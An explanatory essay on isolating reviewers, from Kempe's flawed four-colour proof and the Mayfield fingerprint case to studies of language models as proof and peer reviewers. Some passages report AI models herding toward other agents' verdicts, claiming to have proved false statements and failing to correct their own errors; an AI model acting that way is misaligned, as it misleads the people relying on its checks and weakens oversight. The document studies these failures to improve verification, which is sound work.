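# Keeping reviewers apart to stop a flawed argument from being endorsed: when it works and when shared errors defeat it

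## How a wrong argument gets past several reviewers

Isolating reviewers means keeping the people or AI models who check an argument from seeing one another's verdicts. This is meant to stop a mistake from being accepted because each reviewer trusts the others' approval. It doesn't help when every reviewer, reading alone, overlooks the same mistake. Either or both of these problems could explain why one of the best-known errors in the history of mathematics was accepted.

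### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. It stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that one step fails. The theorem is true, though, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken first proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

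The graph theorist G. A. Dirac set out the steps of Kempe's argument by contradiction in *Percy John Heawood* (1963). Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Once that country is removed, four colours suffice for the rest. Putting the country back and colouring it is hard only if its neighbours already use all four.

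Kempe's technique was to swap two colours in one part of the map. A chain starts at a red country, adds every green country that borders it, then every red country that borders those, and so on until it can grow no more. No other red or green country borders the chain, so swapping red and green throughout it leaves a proper colouring. If the missing country has four neighbours, swapping the right pair of colours once always frees a colour for it.

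Kempe's argument can fail when a country has five neighbours and two of them are red. He turned one red neighbour yellow by a red-yellow exchange and the other green by a red-green exchange, after which red seemed free for the country in the middle. Each exchange is sound on its own, because a chain of countries in the other two colours separates it from the neighbours it must not change. Heawood noticed that the first exchange can recolour countries in the chain that the second one needs. The second exchange can then spread past the broken chain and turn a green neighbour red. "Either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail," he wrote, and he drew a map on which this happens.

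Several capable people had accepted that step. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, an online history, William Story read Kempe's paper before publication, simplified parts of it and presented the proof at Johns Hopkins University. The Edinburgh physicist P. G. Tait, who also worked on the problem, described his own first proofs in *Remarks on the previous Communication* (1880) as more than sufficient but unilluminating, and thought much the same of Kempe's. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) lists an 1880 proof by Tait alongside Kempe's as another false proof that lasted eleven years. According to Wilson's *Maps, Maidens and Molecules* (2002), Cayley and J. J. Sylvester, two of the leading mathematicians of the day, also accepted Kempe's proof.

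Perhaps these readers relied on one another, and a fair amount of evidence supports this. Wilson writes in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that Cayley suggested Kempe submit the paper to the journal, and that Sylvester, who had founded the journal, commissioned it. Both men nominated Kempe for the Royal Society the same year, though MacTutor's *Alfred Bray Kempe* says the nomination was for his work on kinematics, not this proof. Cayley had asked the London Mathematical Society in 1878 whether anyone had settled the question, and he never raised it there again. By 1890 Heawood could call Kempe's argument the "now apparently recognised proof". A mathematician who read it in the 1880s had good social reasons to take it as settled.

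Or perhaps each of them read the proof properly and missed the same step. Story, at least, had worked through it closely enough to simplify it. The paper also made the error hard to see. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* (2002), points out that its sixteen diagrams are simple, that most of them only illustrate definitions, and that none tries the argument on a difficult map. Nearly everything else is prose. Trying Kempe's method on a small sketch would not have helped much either, because it would probably have worked. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, turned the method into a computer procedure and ran it on maps known to defeat it. The procedure never fails on a map of eight countries or fewer. On two nine-country maps, they tried every order of working through the countries, and the procedure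 failed for at most about 14% of the orders on one map and 2% on the other.

It is unclear from the history whether the reviewers relied on one another's opinions or all made the same oversight, and both may have played a part. A reader coming to the proof alone could find the flaw, since Charles de la Vallée Poussin found it again in 1896, apparently unaware of Heawood's paper. The two explanations call for different remedies, and keeping reviewers apart addresses only reliance. Hiding Cayley's opinion from Tait might have made Tait read more sceptically, but Kempe's paper would still have lacked a harder map.

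### Reviewers, panels and their errors

A reviewer, or verifier, is a person, an AI model or a program that reads an argument and accepts or rejects it. Several reviewers form a panel when a rule combines their verdicts on one argument into a single decision. A reviewer or panel makes a false acceptance when it approves an argument that contains a real error, as Kempe's readers did, and a false rejection when it rejects a sound one.

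Many reviewers are now language models, AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and can read and write prose, code and proofs. A user can easily isolate one from earlier opinions by opening a new session, which contains none of the previous conversation.

Three rules for combining verdicts are common. Under majority rule, the panel adopts the verdict of more than half its members. Under unanimity, it decides only when all members agree, and a split leaves the argument undecided, perhaps for another round of checking. Under the third rule, a single rejection is enough to reject the argument.

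How well any of these rules works depends on how often the reviewers make mistakes on the same argument, which we can describe using conditional probability. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of cases with B in which A also happens. For example, a reviewer's miss rate is the probability that they accept an argument given that it contains a flaw.

Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are independent, one reviewer's miss does not change the others' chances, so the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. If they always err together, whenever one misses the flaw, the other two do too. The chance that all three miss it is then 30%, and the panel is no better than any one of its members.

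The table extends the example to all three rules. For sound arguments it supposes that each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| Rule | Accepts a flawed argument, errors independent | Accepts a flawed argument, reviewers always err together | Rejects a sound argument, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 21.6% | 30% | 2.8% |
| Unanimity | 2.7% | 30% | 0.1%, and leaves 27% undecided |
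| Any objection rejects | 2.7% | 30% | 27.1% |

A strict rule accepts few flawed arguments, but it also rejects some sound ones or leaves them undecided. When the reviewers always err on the same arguments, the choice of rule doesn't change how often flawed arguments are accepted.

### How often a single reviewer errs

The 30% is a round figure chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) report measured figures in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, for which they gave six language models proofs of olympiad-level problems. Language models had written the proofs and human experts had graded them. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. It ranged from 76.6% for the weakest model to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one of the three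 sets of proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted 5% of the flawed ones when it reasoned at length, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 14% on a low reasoning setting.

These rates depend partly on the instructions a model is given. One set of instructions, which demanded strict step-by-step grading, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% and generally pushed models towards rejecting sound proofs. Naik and colleagues also built a panel from a single small model by running it twelve times under eight different sets of instructions and accepting a proof only if at least eight runs approved. This reduced the small model's false acceptances to 14%, level with Gemini's.

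The researchers found that when models approved flawed proofs, they often either repeated the faulty reasoning and declared it valid, or supplied a missing justification themselves and treated it as the author's. Human readers of a fluent argument will recognise both mistakes.

Reviewers have more trouble with harder mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test that includes doctoral-level material, found that leading models still miss critical errors when they check proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), checkers built on GPT-5.4 repeatedly accepted invalid research-level proofs and objected to valid ones over gaps that did not exist. A system that verified each step strictly found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of the eleven valid ones. The sample of twenty-one proofs is small, but the large difference suggests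 that a reviewer's procedure matters a good deal.

Models are also improving fast, so GPT-5.2's figures probably overstate the newest models' error rates on competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test that asks models to prove false statements. In March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved them. On the August version, GPT-6 Astra never made that claim in 168 responses. The test covers writing proofs, and a model that rarely accepts its own flawed arguments may still accept someone else's, but at least some of the gain very likely carries over to reviewing.

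Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives counts of errors for reviewers to catch in preprints, which authors post before any referee has read them, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract each paper's main theorems and search for counterexamples. Among 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, the model flagged major errors, meaning that a central claim needs reworking, in about 6% and errors with a simple repair in another 30%. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the shares were 1.5% and 16%.

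Gehrunger thinks that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. He adds that errors may be harder for a model to find in an argument that AI wrote. The lower rate of major errors comes to just two papers, so its exact size means little. Another reason to treat all these counts as low estimates is that a search for counterexamples can find false theorems but not broken proofs of true ones, so it would have missed the error in Kempe's paper.

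Independence matters more as individual reviewers improve. If three reviewers each miss 30% of flawed arguments, they let through about eleven times as many when their errors always coincide as when their errors are independent. At GPT-5.2's miss rate of 5%, three reviewers would let through one flawed argument in 20 if their errors always coincided, which is 400 times as many as the one in 8,000 they would let through if their errors were independent.

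### The argument for isolation

The case for keeping reviewers apart, and for trusting them when they then agree, rests on five premises:

1. Seeing an endorsement makes a reviewer likelier to endorse.
2. Hiding endorsements removes that effect.
3. What discussion would have added is worth less than what isolation gains.
4. Reviewers who do not influence each other err independently.
5. Independent errors rarely coincide, so agreement is strong evidence.

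Premises 1 to 3 support isolating reviewers, but any of them could be false even if the others are true. Reviewers might pay little attention to earlier verdicts. Hiding those verdicts might leave other signs of approval visible, as it would have left Cayley's and Sylvester's support for Kempe. And discussion can spread a correct objection as well as a mistaken approval. In the majority row of the table, the panel accepts 21.6% of flawed arguments. This includes the 18.9% of flawed arguments where one reviewer saw the flaw but was outvoted two to one. If that reviewer could have shown the others a map like Heawood's, the panel might have rejected the argument.

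Premise 5 is mostly arithmetic, as the 2.7% figure illustrates. The argument depends most on premise 4, which uses what reviewers could see to draw a conclusion about how their mistakes coincide. Reviewers who never communicate may still make the same mistake at the same step. Anyone who doubts premise 4 can still accept premises 1 to 3 and keep isolating reviewers, but they can't take three approvals to mean a 2.7% chance of a missed flaw, because the true figure could be anywhere up to 30%.

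## How one reviewer's approval spreads to the next

Premise 1 of the argument for isolation is that seeing an endorsement makes a reviewer more likely to endorse. This can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another. A mathematician reading Kempe's paper in 1885 might know that Cayley and Sylvester accept it but feel uneasy about the step with two colour exchanges.

The mathematician might accept the proof because two such experts seem less likely to be wrong than one uneasy reader. This is a cascade, which *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines as a situation where a person's action does not depend on their private information. A reviewer in a cascade may well have noticed the flaw but approves the argument anyway, because they give more weight to the earlier approvals.

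A mathematician who still believes the step is wrong might also go along to win approval or avoid a dispute. This is conformity in the narrow sense, which psychologists call normative influence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) contrasts it with informational influence, which means using other people's opinions as evidence.

Anchoring happens earlier, while the reviewer is reading. A mathematician who starts out believing the proof is correct may check that each exchange works on its own but never think to try them together, and so have no private doubt to suppress.

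Finally, the mathematician might read Story's simplified version and find its reasoning convincing. This is persuasion by reasons, which needs more than a verdict.

A secret ballot would reveal the doubts of a reviewer who was only conforming. It would not change the verdict of a reviewer in a cascade, who sincerely thinks the others know better. Asking reviewers to record a verdict before they learn anyone else's would preserve the doubts of both. To prevent anchoring, though, earlier verdicts have to stay hidden until the reviewer has finished reading.

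### How a cascade forms

Bikhchandani and colleagues model people who decide one after another whether to adopt something, each seeing what the earlier ones chose. To apply the model to reviewing, suppose that an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that the reviewers' own readings are independent and each right 70% of the time. Each reviewer sees the earlier verdicts without the reasons for them, weighs them correctly, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

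The first reviewer relies only on their own reading, so their verdict reveals it. Suppose they accept. If the second reviewer's reading is also favourable, they accept too. If it is unfavourable, the two readings cancel out and the second reviewer tosses a coin.

A third reviewer who sees two approvals knows that the first reflects a favourable reading and that the second reflects either a favourable reading or a coin toss. The chance of two approvals is:

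- for a sound argument, 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- for a flawed argument, 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

Suppose the third reviewer thinks they have found a flaw. An unfavourable reading has a 30% chance if the argument is sound and a 70% chance if it is flawed. Multiplying the earlier probabilities by these gives 0.1785 for sound and 0.1365 for flawed. The argument still has a 57% chance of being sound, so the third reviewer accepts it despite their own reading. In general, if each reading is right with probability *p*, the chance that the argument is sound is (1 + *p*)/3, which is above one half whenever *p* is.

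The fourth reviewer can work out that the third would have accepted either way, so the third approval adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also accepts, as does everyone after them. Two initial rejections start a run of rejections in the same way.

A cascade forms after two reviewers unless their verdicts differ. The verdicts differ only if the two readings differ, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the second reviewer's coin toss then goes against the first verdict. The combined probability is *p*(1 − *p*), or 21%, so a cascade has formed after two reviewers with probability 79%. If it hasn't, the third reviewer is in the same position as the first and the process starts again. After four reviewers, the probability of a cascade is about 96%.

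In the long run, about 25% of these cascades are wrong. A flawed argument gets two approvals 19.5% of the time and two rejections 59.5% of the time. The process restarts in the remaining cases, so the share of wrong cascades is 0.195/0.79.

The table compares nine reviewers who judge one after another with isolated reviewers who vote by majority. The figures for isolated reviewers assume their errors are independent.

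| Accuracy of each reading | Wrong majority, nine in sequence | Wrong majority, three isolated | Wrong majority, nine isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 9.9% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Nine reviewers who see each other's verdicts do worse than three who don't. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, nine reviewing in sequence err only about five percentage points less often than one reviewing alone. Later reviewers read the argument as accurately as earlier ones, but in a cascade they follow the earlier verdicts, so their own readings don't affect the result.

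Banerjee (1992) reaches much the same conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In his example, a hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, all knowing that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first's, so the second person goes by the initial odds and chooses A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, and all one hundred end up at A.

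Each person in the story chooses sensibly, but when the second person ignores their own information, they also withhold it from everyone behind them. Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality. He points out that if people didn't yet know their places in the queue, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. This argument for isolating reviewers holds even if none of them is timid or careless.

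### What the model takes for granted

The most important assumption is that reviewers see earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which everyone can see the private information behind earlier decisions. In that model, a person who follows the crowd still reveals their own information to those who decide later, and a long enough run of contrary information reverses the crowd's choice. In reviewing, the third reviewer would accept the argument but report the suspected flaw, and the fourth would take that report into account.

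A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can break it. Even after a thousand approvals, the next reviewer knows that they reflect at most two more favourable readings than unfavourable ones, and possibly just one favourable reading and a coin toss. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal weaker than a single private reading can end the cascade. In their model, a proof accepted for eleven years would be no harder to overturn than one accepted for a week. In practice, reputation probably makes long-accepted results harder to challenge.

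The order of reviewers matters too. If the most accurate reviewer goes first, every later reviewer copies that verdict regardless of their own reading, so the panel is only as accurate as its first member. If the first reviewer is slightly less accurate than the others, the second relies on their own reading, and later reviewers learn more. If a panel must show verdicts in sequence, it would do better to hear from its most respected member late.

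The accept-or-reject format also loses information. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the correct one. If a reviewer reports 57% confidence instead of a plain "accept", later reviewers can see the doubt. Conference scores on a short scale give more information than a plain verdict but less than a percentage.

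Finally, the model assumes that private readings are independent (premise 4). If reviewers tend to miss the same flaw even without contact, the table's columns for isolated reviewers are too optimistic.

### Following the crowd among people

Bikhchandani and colleagues apply their model to medicine, where doctors often lack the time to examine the evidence for a procedure. For decades, surgeons routinely removed children's tonsils without support from controlled studies, and most of the operations were unnecessary. In England in 1938, the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times the average in others, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. Local cascades could explain this pattern, but so could a few influential teachers persuading their students. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest not telling a second doctor what the first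 one concluded.

Experiments can separate these explanations better, though not always completely. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines in a group, and researchers usually attribute the results to social pressure. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that participants may instead have taken the others' answers as evidence of the correct answer. Anderson and Holt's 1997 experiment tested a version of the cascade model in a laboratory, using draws from an urn as participants' private information. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* cites this line of work as showing that human choices can match the rational calculation.

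A larger study let the crowd's preferences develop on their own. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2006 Music Lab study, in which the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered participants 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw how often earlier ones had downloaded each song, and others did not. In each of two experiments, those who saw download counts were split into eight groups, and each group saw only its own counts. Songs that were popular early tended to stay popular, and different songs won in different groups. Success was more unequal and harder to predict than among participants who saw no counts.

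These crowds partly recovered. Hashemi and colleagues correlated the songs' popularity ranking with their ranking by appeal to people who saw no counts. In the experiment that arranged the songs randomly, the correlation rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second. It rose in 15 of the 16 groups across both experiments. The crowds did better than the cascade model predicts, probably because listeners kept acting on what they heard.

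Hashemi and colleagues also mention a 2011 experiment in which Lorenz and co-workers found that social influence reduced the diversity of people's judgments. This matters because averaging estimates works best when their errors point in different directions. In a 2013 experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, a single arbitrary positive rating was enough to start herding.

### Following the crowd among language models

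Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with thirteen language models. Each simulated participant saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. They ran each model as one isolated population of 1,440 participants and as sixteen populations of 720 in which each participant saw how many recommendations the songs already had. In eight of the sixteen, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

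The researchers measured herding by comparing each song's share of recommendations with its share in the isolated population. They multiplied the first share by the logarithm of its ratio to the second, then added up the results for all songs. This total, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares are identical. The models' divergence averaged about nine times the human figure when songs were in random order, and four times when popular songs came first.

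The models were also less likely to recover when popular songs came first. In that condition, the match between popularity and isolated appeal barely changed on average from the first half to the second, and for all thirteen models the choices of the first 30 participants predicted later popularity better than the songs' isolated appeal did.

There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to reviewing. First, popularity influenced which songs participants opened as well as whether they recommended them, whereas a reviewer usually has to read the assigned argument. Herding decreased when participants could open twelve songs instead of four, though the main pattern remained. Second, the comparison with people is loose because the human participants listened to music and the models read lyrics.

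More capable models herded less. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between a general capability score and divergence was −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55 when the order was random. GPT-5 came close to the human figure. Newer, stronger models are now available, and they probably herd less on a task this simple. This is less clear for a proof at the limit of a model's ability, where the model is likely to be less certain.

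*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* tested the effect of being unsure by giving nine models a task based on the cascade experiments. In each trial, a model received one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, then chose between two answers, such as appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis. The prompt gave the reliability of the clue and of each adviser as 66.7% in the medical task, 70% in an investment task and 55% in a legal one.

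The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 matches the rational calculation, and a higher weight means that a model gave the source too much influence. In the medical and investment tasks, the models underweighted both their own clue and the advisers. In the legal task, where every source was barely better than a coin toss, they gave the advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81.

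So the models relied too heavily on others when the others' answers were least reliable. The paper calls this a "normative-like" amplification, but the answers alone cannot show that a model was seeking approval. It may have overestimated how much three weak opinions are worth. Either way, in reviewing, earlier approvals may carry the most excess weight on hard arguments, where each approval deserves the least weight.

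### When a score changes the review

In the cascade task, the models received their private clue ready-made. Real reviewers have to form a judgment by reading, and an earlier verdict can influence how they read. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested this on 98 health research papers that specialists had already scored from 1 to 4. Three language models reviewed the papers, sometimes with a score in the prompt and sometimes without.

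When Preiss and Yang supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn, the model's final score matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases. A model that ignored the supplied score would match it 25% of the time, because exactly one of the four would equal its own score. The supplied score therefore had a real but modest influence, with a correlation of 0.32 between supplied and final scores. When the supplied score was the specialists' own, the largest model's agreement with them rose from 64% to 84%.

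The text of the reviews changed along with the scores. When a model had scored a paper too low and the supplied score corrected it, the share of sentences about strengths typically rose by 5.6 percentage points and the share about weaknesses fell by 3.3. When the score stayed too low, the changes were smaller. Someone who read only the finished review could not tell that a supplied score had helped produce its favourable case for the paper.

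Supplying a low score did much less to help the models find what was wrong. When a model had scored a paper too high, its guided review covered only about a fifth to a quarter of the weaknesses that specialists had noted, even if its score came down. When it had scored a paper too low, its guided review covered over three quarters of the strengths. So warning a reviewer that an argument is bad may change its verdict without helping it find the flaw. The models in this study were fairly old, two were small, and the prompt presented the score as guidance, so a current model that merely sees a colleague's score might respond differently.

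One reviewer's reasons can influence another even without a score. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The older version, Opus 4.6, was much more lenient than Opus 5.5. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from their critiques and asked both versions to rate each paper from the critique alone. When the critique came from the newer version instead of the older one, the share of papers given an accepting score fell by 35 percentage points.

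Tone explains only part of this. With GPT-6.1 Sol as an outside judge, the gap was also 35 points, and rewriting the critiques to remove evaluative language while keeping every technical point reduced it only to 24. The newer version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for the older one. A judge that saw only the critique had little basis for disagreeing with it, but the gap was still 36 points on the 22 papers where the two Opus versions could also see the paper itself.

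This kind of influence may be desirable. GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the papers for 83% of the weaknesses that the newer version raised, so many of the objections that lowered the ratings were probably real. A panel that only wants to stop cascades would hide verdicts and share reasons. However, the choice of reasons can depend on an earlier verdict, as in the reviews written under a supplied score.

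### A full panel of AI reviewers

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of premise 1 on actual reviewing in *Second Opinions or Echoes*. They had up to eight language models from different companies review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models went through the same stages as human reviewers: separate reviews, replies from the authors, a discussion, and a final decision by an area chair, the official who weighs the reviews.

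Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 agreed most closely. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Their pooled reviews still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Discussion did not cause these problems, because the models had not yet read each other's work.

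Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), a news account of the study, reports that the models' ratings moved closer together after they read each other's reviews, but agreed no better with human ratings. An outsider who saw the final scores might trust them more because of the stronger consensus, although the panel was no more accurate by this measure. The convergence is therefore harmful even if the average score was no worse than before.

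The study also tested how reviews influence whoever makes the final decision. Nine AI adjudicators read the reviews of each paper and recommended acceptance or rejection. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. After reading the AI reviews of one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine recommended accepting it, but a majority agreed with the rejection when they read the human reviews instead.

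These figures are consistent with errors spreading from the reviews to the adjudicators, but part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The conference's area chairs had based their decisions on the human reviews, so an adjudicator who reads the same reviews is more likely to reach the same decision. The adjudicators also read full reviews, not just scores, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether they followed the reviewers' verdicts, as in a cascade, or were persuaded by their reasons.

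All of these results are measured against human judgment rather than truth, and human judgments of conference papers are very noisy. Guo found that across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one human reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. The conference may have been wrong about some of the papers on which nine adjudicators contradicted it. A proof with a known flaw would give a clearer answer, because one could count how many reviewers accept it before and after they see another reviewer's approval.

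Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including choosing more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging the models from conforming. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. An instruction not to conform can at best lead a model to defend an objection it already has, so it doesn't help with the weaknesses that all eight models missed when they reviewed the paper separately.

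## What isolation hides, and from whom

A reviewer who is told not to conform can still see the earlier verdicts. Isolation hides them, and according to premise 2, this removes their influence. Whether it does depends on what else the reviewer can see.

Calling a reviewer "isolated" therefore means little until we know which information is missing. Six kinds matter most.

| Hidden from the reviewer | Influence this blocks | What the reviewer can no longer check |
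|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Cascades, conformity and anchoring | Whether anyone else has doubts |
| Other reviewers' reasons | Persuasion by a mistaken defence or objection | Whether someone else's objection is correct |
| The author's working, such as drafts and failed attempts | Following the author's reasoning into the same mistake | Whether the author really ran a test, or left out a bad result |
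| Earlier review rounds | Assuming that an earlier round settled a point | Whether the author repaired a known fault or only reworded it |
| The author's identity | Deference to a reputation, or prejudice | The author's track record and conflicts of interest |
| Shared notes or memory | Relying on a stored claim that nobody proved | Whether someone has already refuted a claim |

These kinds of information overlap, so hiding one achieves little if another reveals the same thing. Reasons, for example, usually reveal the verdict. When Guo removed the scores from AI critiques of conference papers, the harsher critiques still led to much lower ratings.

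Isolation keeps reviewers from learning each other's opinions, so it differs from anonymity, which hides names. The download counts in the Music Lab study influenced listeners without naming anyone. Two referees who know each other well can still work in isolation if neither learns what the other thinks of the paper.

Isolating reviewers is different from dividing the work among them. An editor might ask one referee to check a paper's calculations and another to check its citations, whether or not they see each other's reports. If both approve, only one referee has checked each part. Isolated reviewers can have the same task, and they can be sessions of the same language model, although using a different model may have advantages of its own.

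### The Mayfield fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for international help identifying it. The FBI matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and arrested him on 6 May. Two weeks later the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

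The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) details who examined the print and what they knew. Terry Green, an FBI supervisor, searched a database and got a list of 20 similar prints. Mayfield's was fourth, and Green judged it a match. The FBI required a second examiner to verify every match, and that examiner always knew that a colleague had already declared a match. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, verified Green's match. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, then reviewed the comparison and agreed.

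Wieners told investigators that his colleagues' conclusions had biased his own review because he thought highly of both men. The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's finger and had worried him from the start, but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch. Two other examiners looked at the print informally and also noticed differences, but neither had time for a full comparison, and the identification went ahead.

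It is less clear whether knowing the verdict misled Massey. He declined an interview and left no notes, and colleagues said another examiner's opinion would not have swayed him. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that the procedure had biased him. It gave weight to the fact that Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed outside expert, also matched the print to Mayfield.

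Moses had no colleagues at the FBI to please, so conformity probably doesn't explain his mistake. But the court had appointed him to review an identification the FBI had already made, so he probably knew the FBI's verdict and could have taken it as evidence, as a reviewer in a cascade does.

Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were also remarkably alike. Ten of the details that FBI examiners used to match the print to Mayfield later helped them match it to Daoud. The search picked out the closest prints from a database of more than 47 million people, so an examiner who knew nothing of Green's verdict would have faced the same lookalike. The Spanish examiners knew that the FBI had named Mayfield, but they still reported on 13 April that his print did not match.

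Another cause was how the examiners compared the prints. After finding up to ten similarities, they began to see further details in the unclear Madrid print that were not there, because Mayfield's clear print suggested them. The inquiry calls this circular reasoning. Hiding Green's verdict from Massey would not have prevented it, since Massey would still have had to look at both prints.

### Blind verification

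In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. After the error, the FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts, which recommended adopting blind verification, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Some members thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations.

If examiners ask for verification only when they have found a match, the request reveals their conclusion even if the conclusion itself is withheld. To address this, an FBI review team proposed that in one verification per laboratory report, the second examiner would receive a decoy pair of prints along with the real pair. In up to 10% of these packages, none of the prints would match, and some would be hard to tell apart.

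The DOJ Office of the Inspector General supported the idea but objected that, in a case with several identifications, examiners could tell which verification was blind and take more care over it than the others. It suggested instead putting non-matching prints into a small share of all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them. One of its consultants warned that convincing lookalikes are rare, so it might be hard to find decoys that a superficial comparison would not expose.

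The inquiry was also concerned about how disagreements were resolved. When a verifier disagreed, a supervisor had to settle the matter, which could mean talking the verifier into agreement or declaring one of the two examiners wrong. Wieners had never had to settle such a dispute since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. That could mean that the first examiners were careful, or that the verifiers rarely objected. The inquiry suggested that new examiners should start over whenever a verifier refused to confirm a match.

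By the time the DOJ Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* in 2011, FBI examiners had to finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any known print. This addresses circular reasoning because the record shows which details they found unaided. The laboratory had also introduced blind verification in certain cases, including those with a single identification, according to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*. The Office also said that the new procedures encouraged examiners to feel free to disagree.

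There is little evidence on how many errors isolating reviewers prevents. After the Mayfield case, the FBI rechecked 16 earlier matches that came from database searches with digital images. Different examiners, who did not know the original conclusions, confirmed all 16. This is reassuring about those cases, but a recheck that finds no errors doesn't show whether blind examiners are better at finding them.

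### Examiners who knew the first verdict

In a 2009 experiment, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim tested whether knowing a verdict changes a verification. They divided fingerprint specialists into three groups. A control group compared prints without background information. A second group received a report that suggested conclusions. An internationally known expert presented the conclusions to the third group as his own and described the case they supposedly came from.

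The information influenced the specialists but did not lead them to make errors. If anything, it made them more reluctant to commit themselves. Laypeople in a similar experiment were more strongly affected.

By contrast, the National Institute of Justice's *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions* (2006) describes research by Itiel Dror and colleagues, who found that irrelevant and misleading information about a case could make examiners' decisions inconsistent. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), says the subject needs more research.

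These results make premise 2 less important for experienced examiners than the Mayfield case might suggest, at least in a laboratory. But volunteers in a study have good reason to suspect a trap. In casework, nearly every match that reaches a verifier is probably correct, so an examiner can defer to colleagues for years without making a visible mistake.

### Checking in a fresh session

People can't forget an earlier reviewer's verdict on request, but a language model can review the argument in a fresh session that doesn't include it. A fresh session also leaves out any record that the model wrote the argument itself, which may matter as much.

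*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Tsui, which found that models can correct an error when it comes from an outside source but often fail to correct the same error in their own output. The average failure rate across 14 models was 64.5%. These failures fell by 89.3% when Tsui added a remark that began with "Wait" and suggested there might be an error. So the models were able to find most of these errors but did not do so without the remark. Many current models write such remarks without prompting, so their failure rates may be lower.

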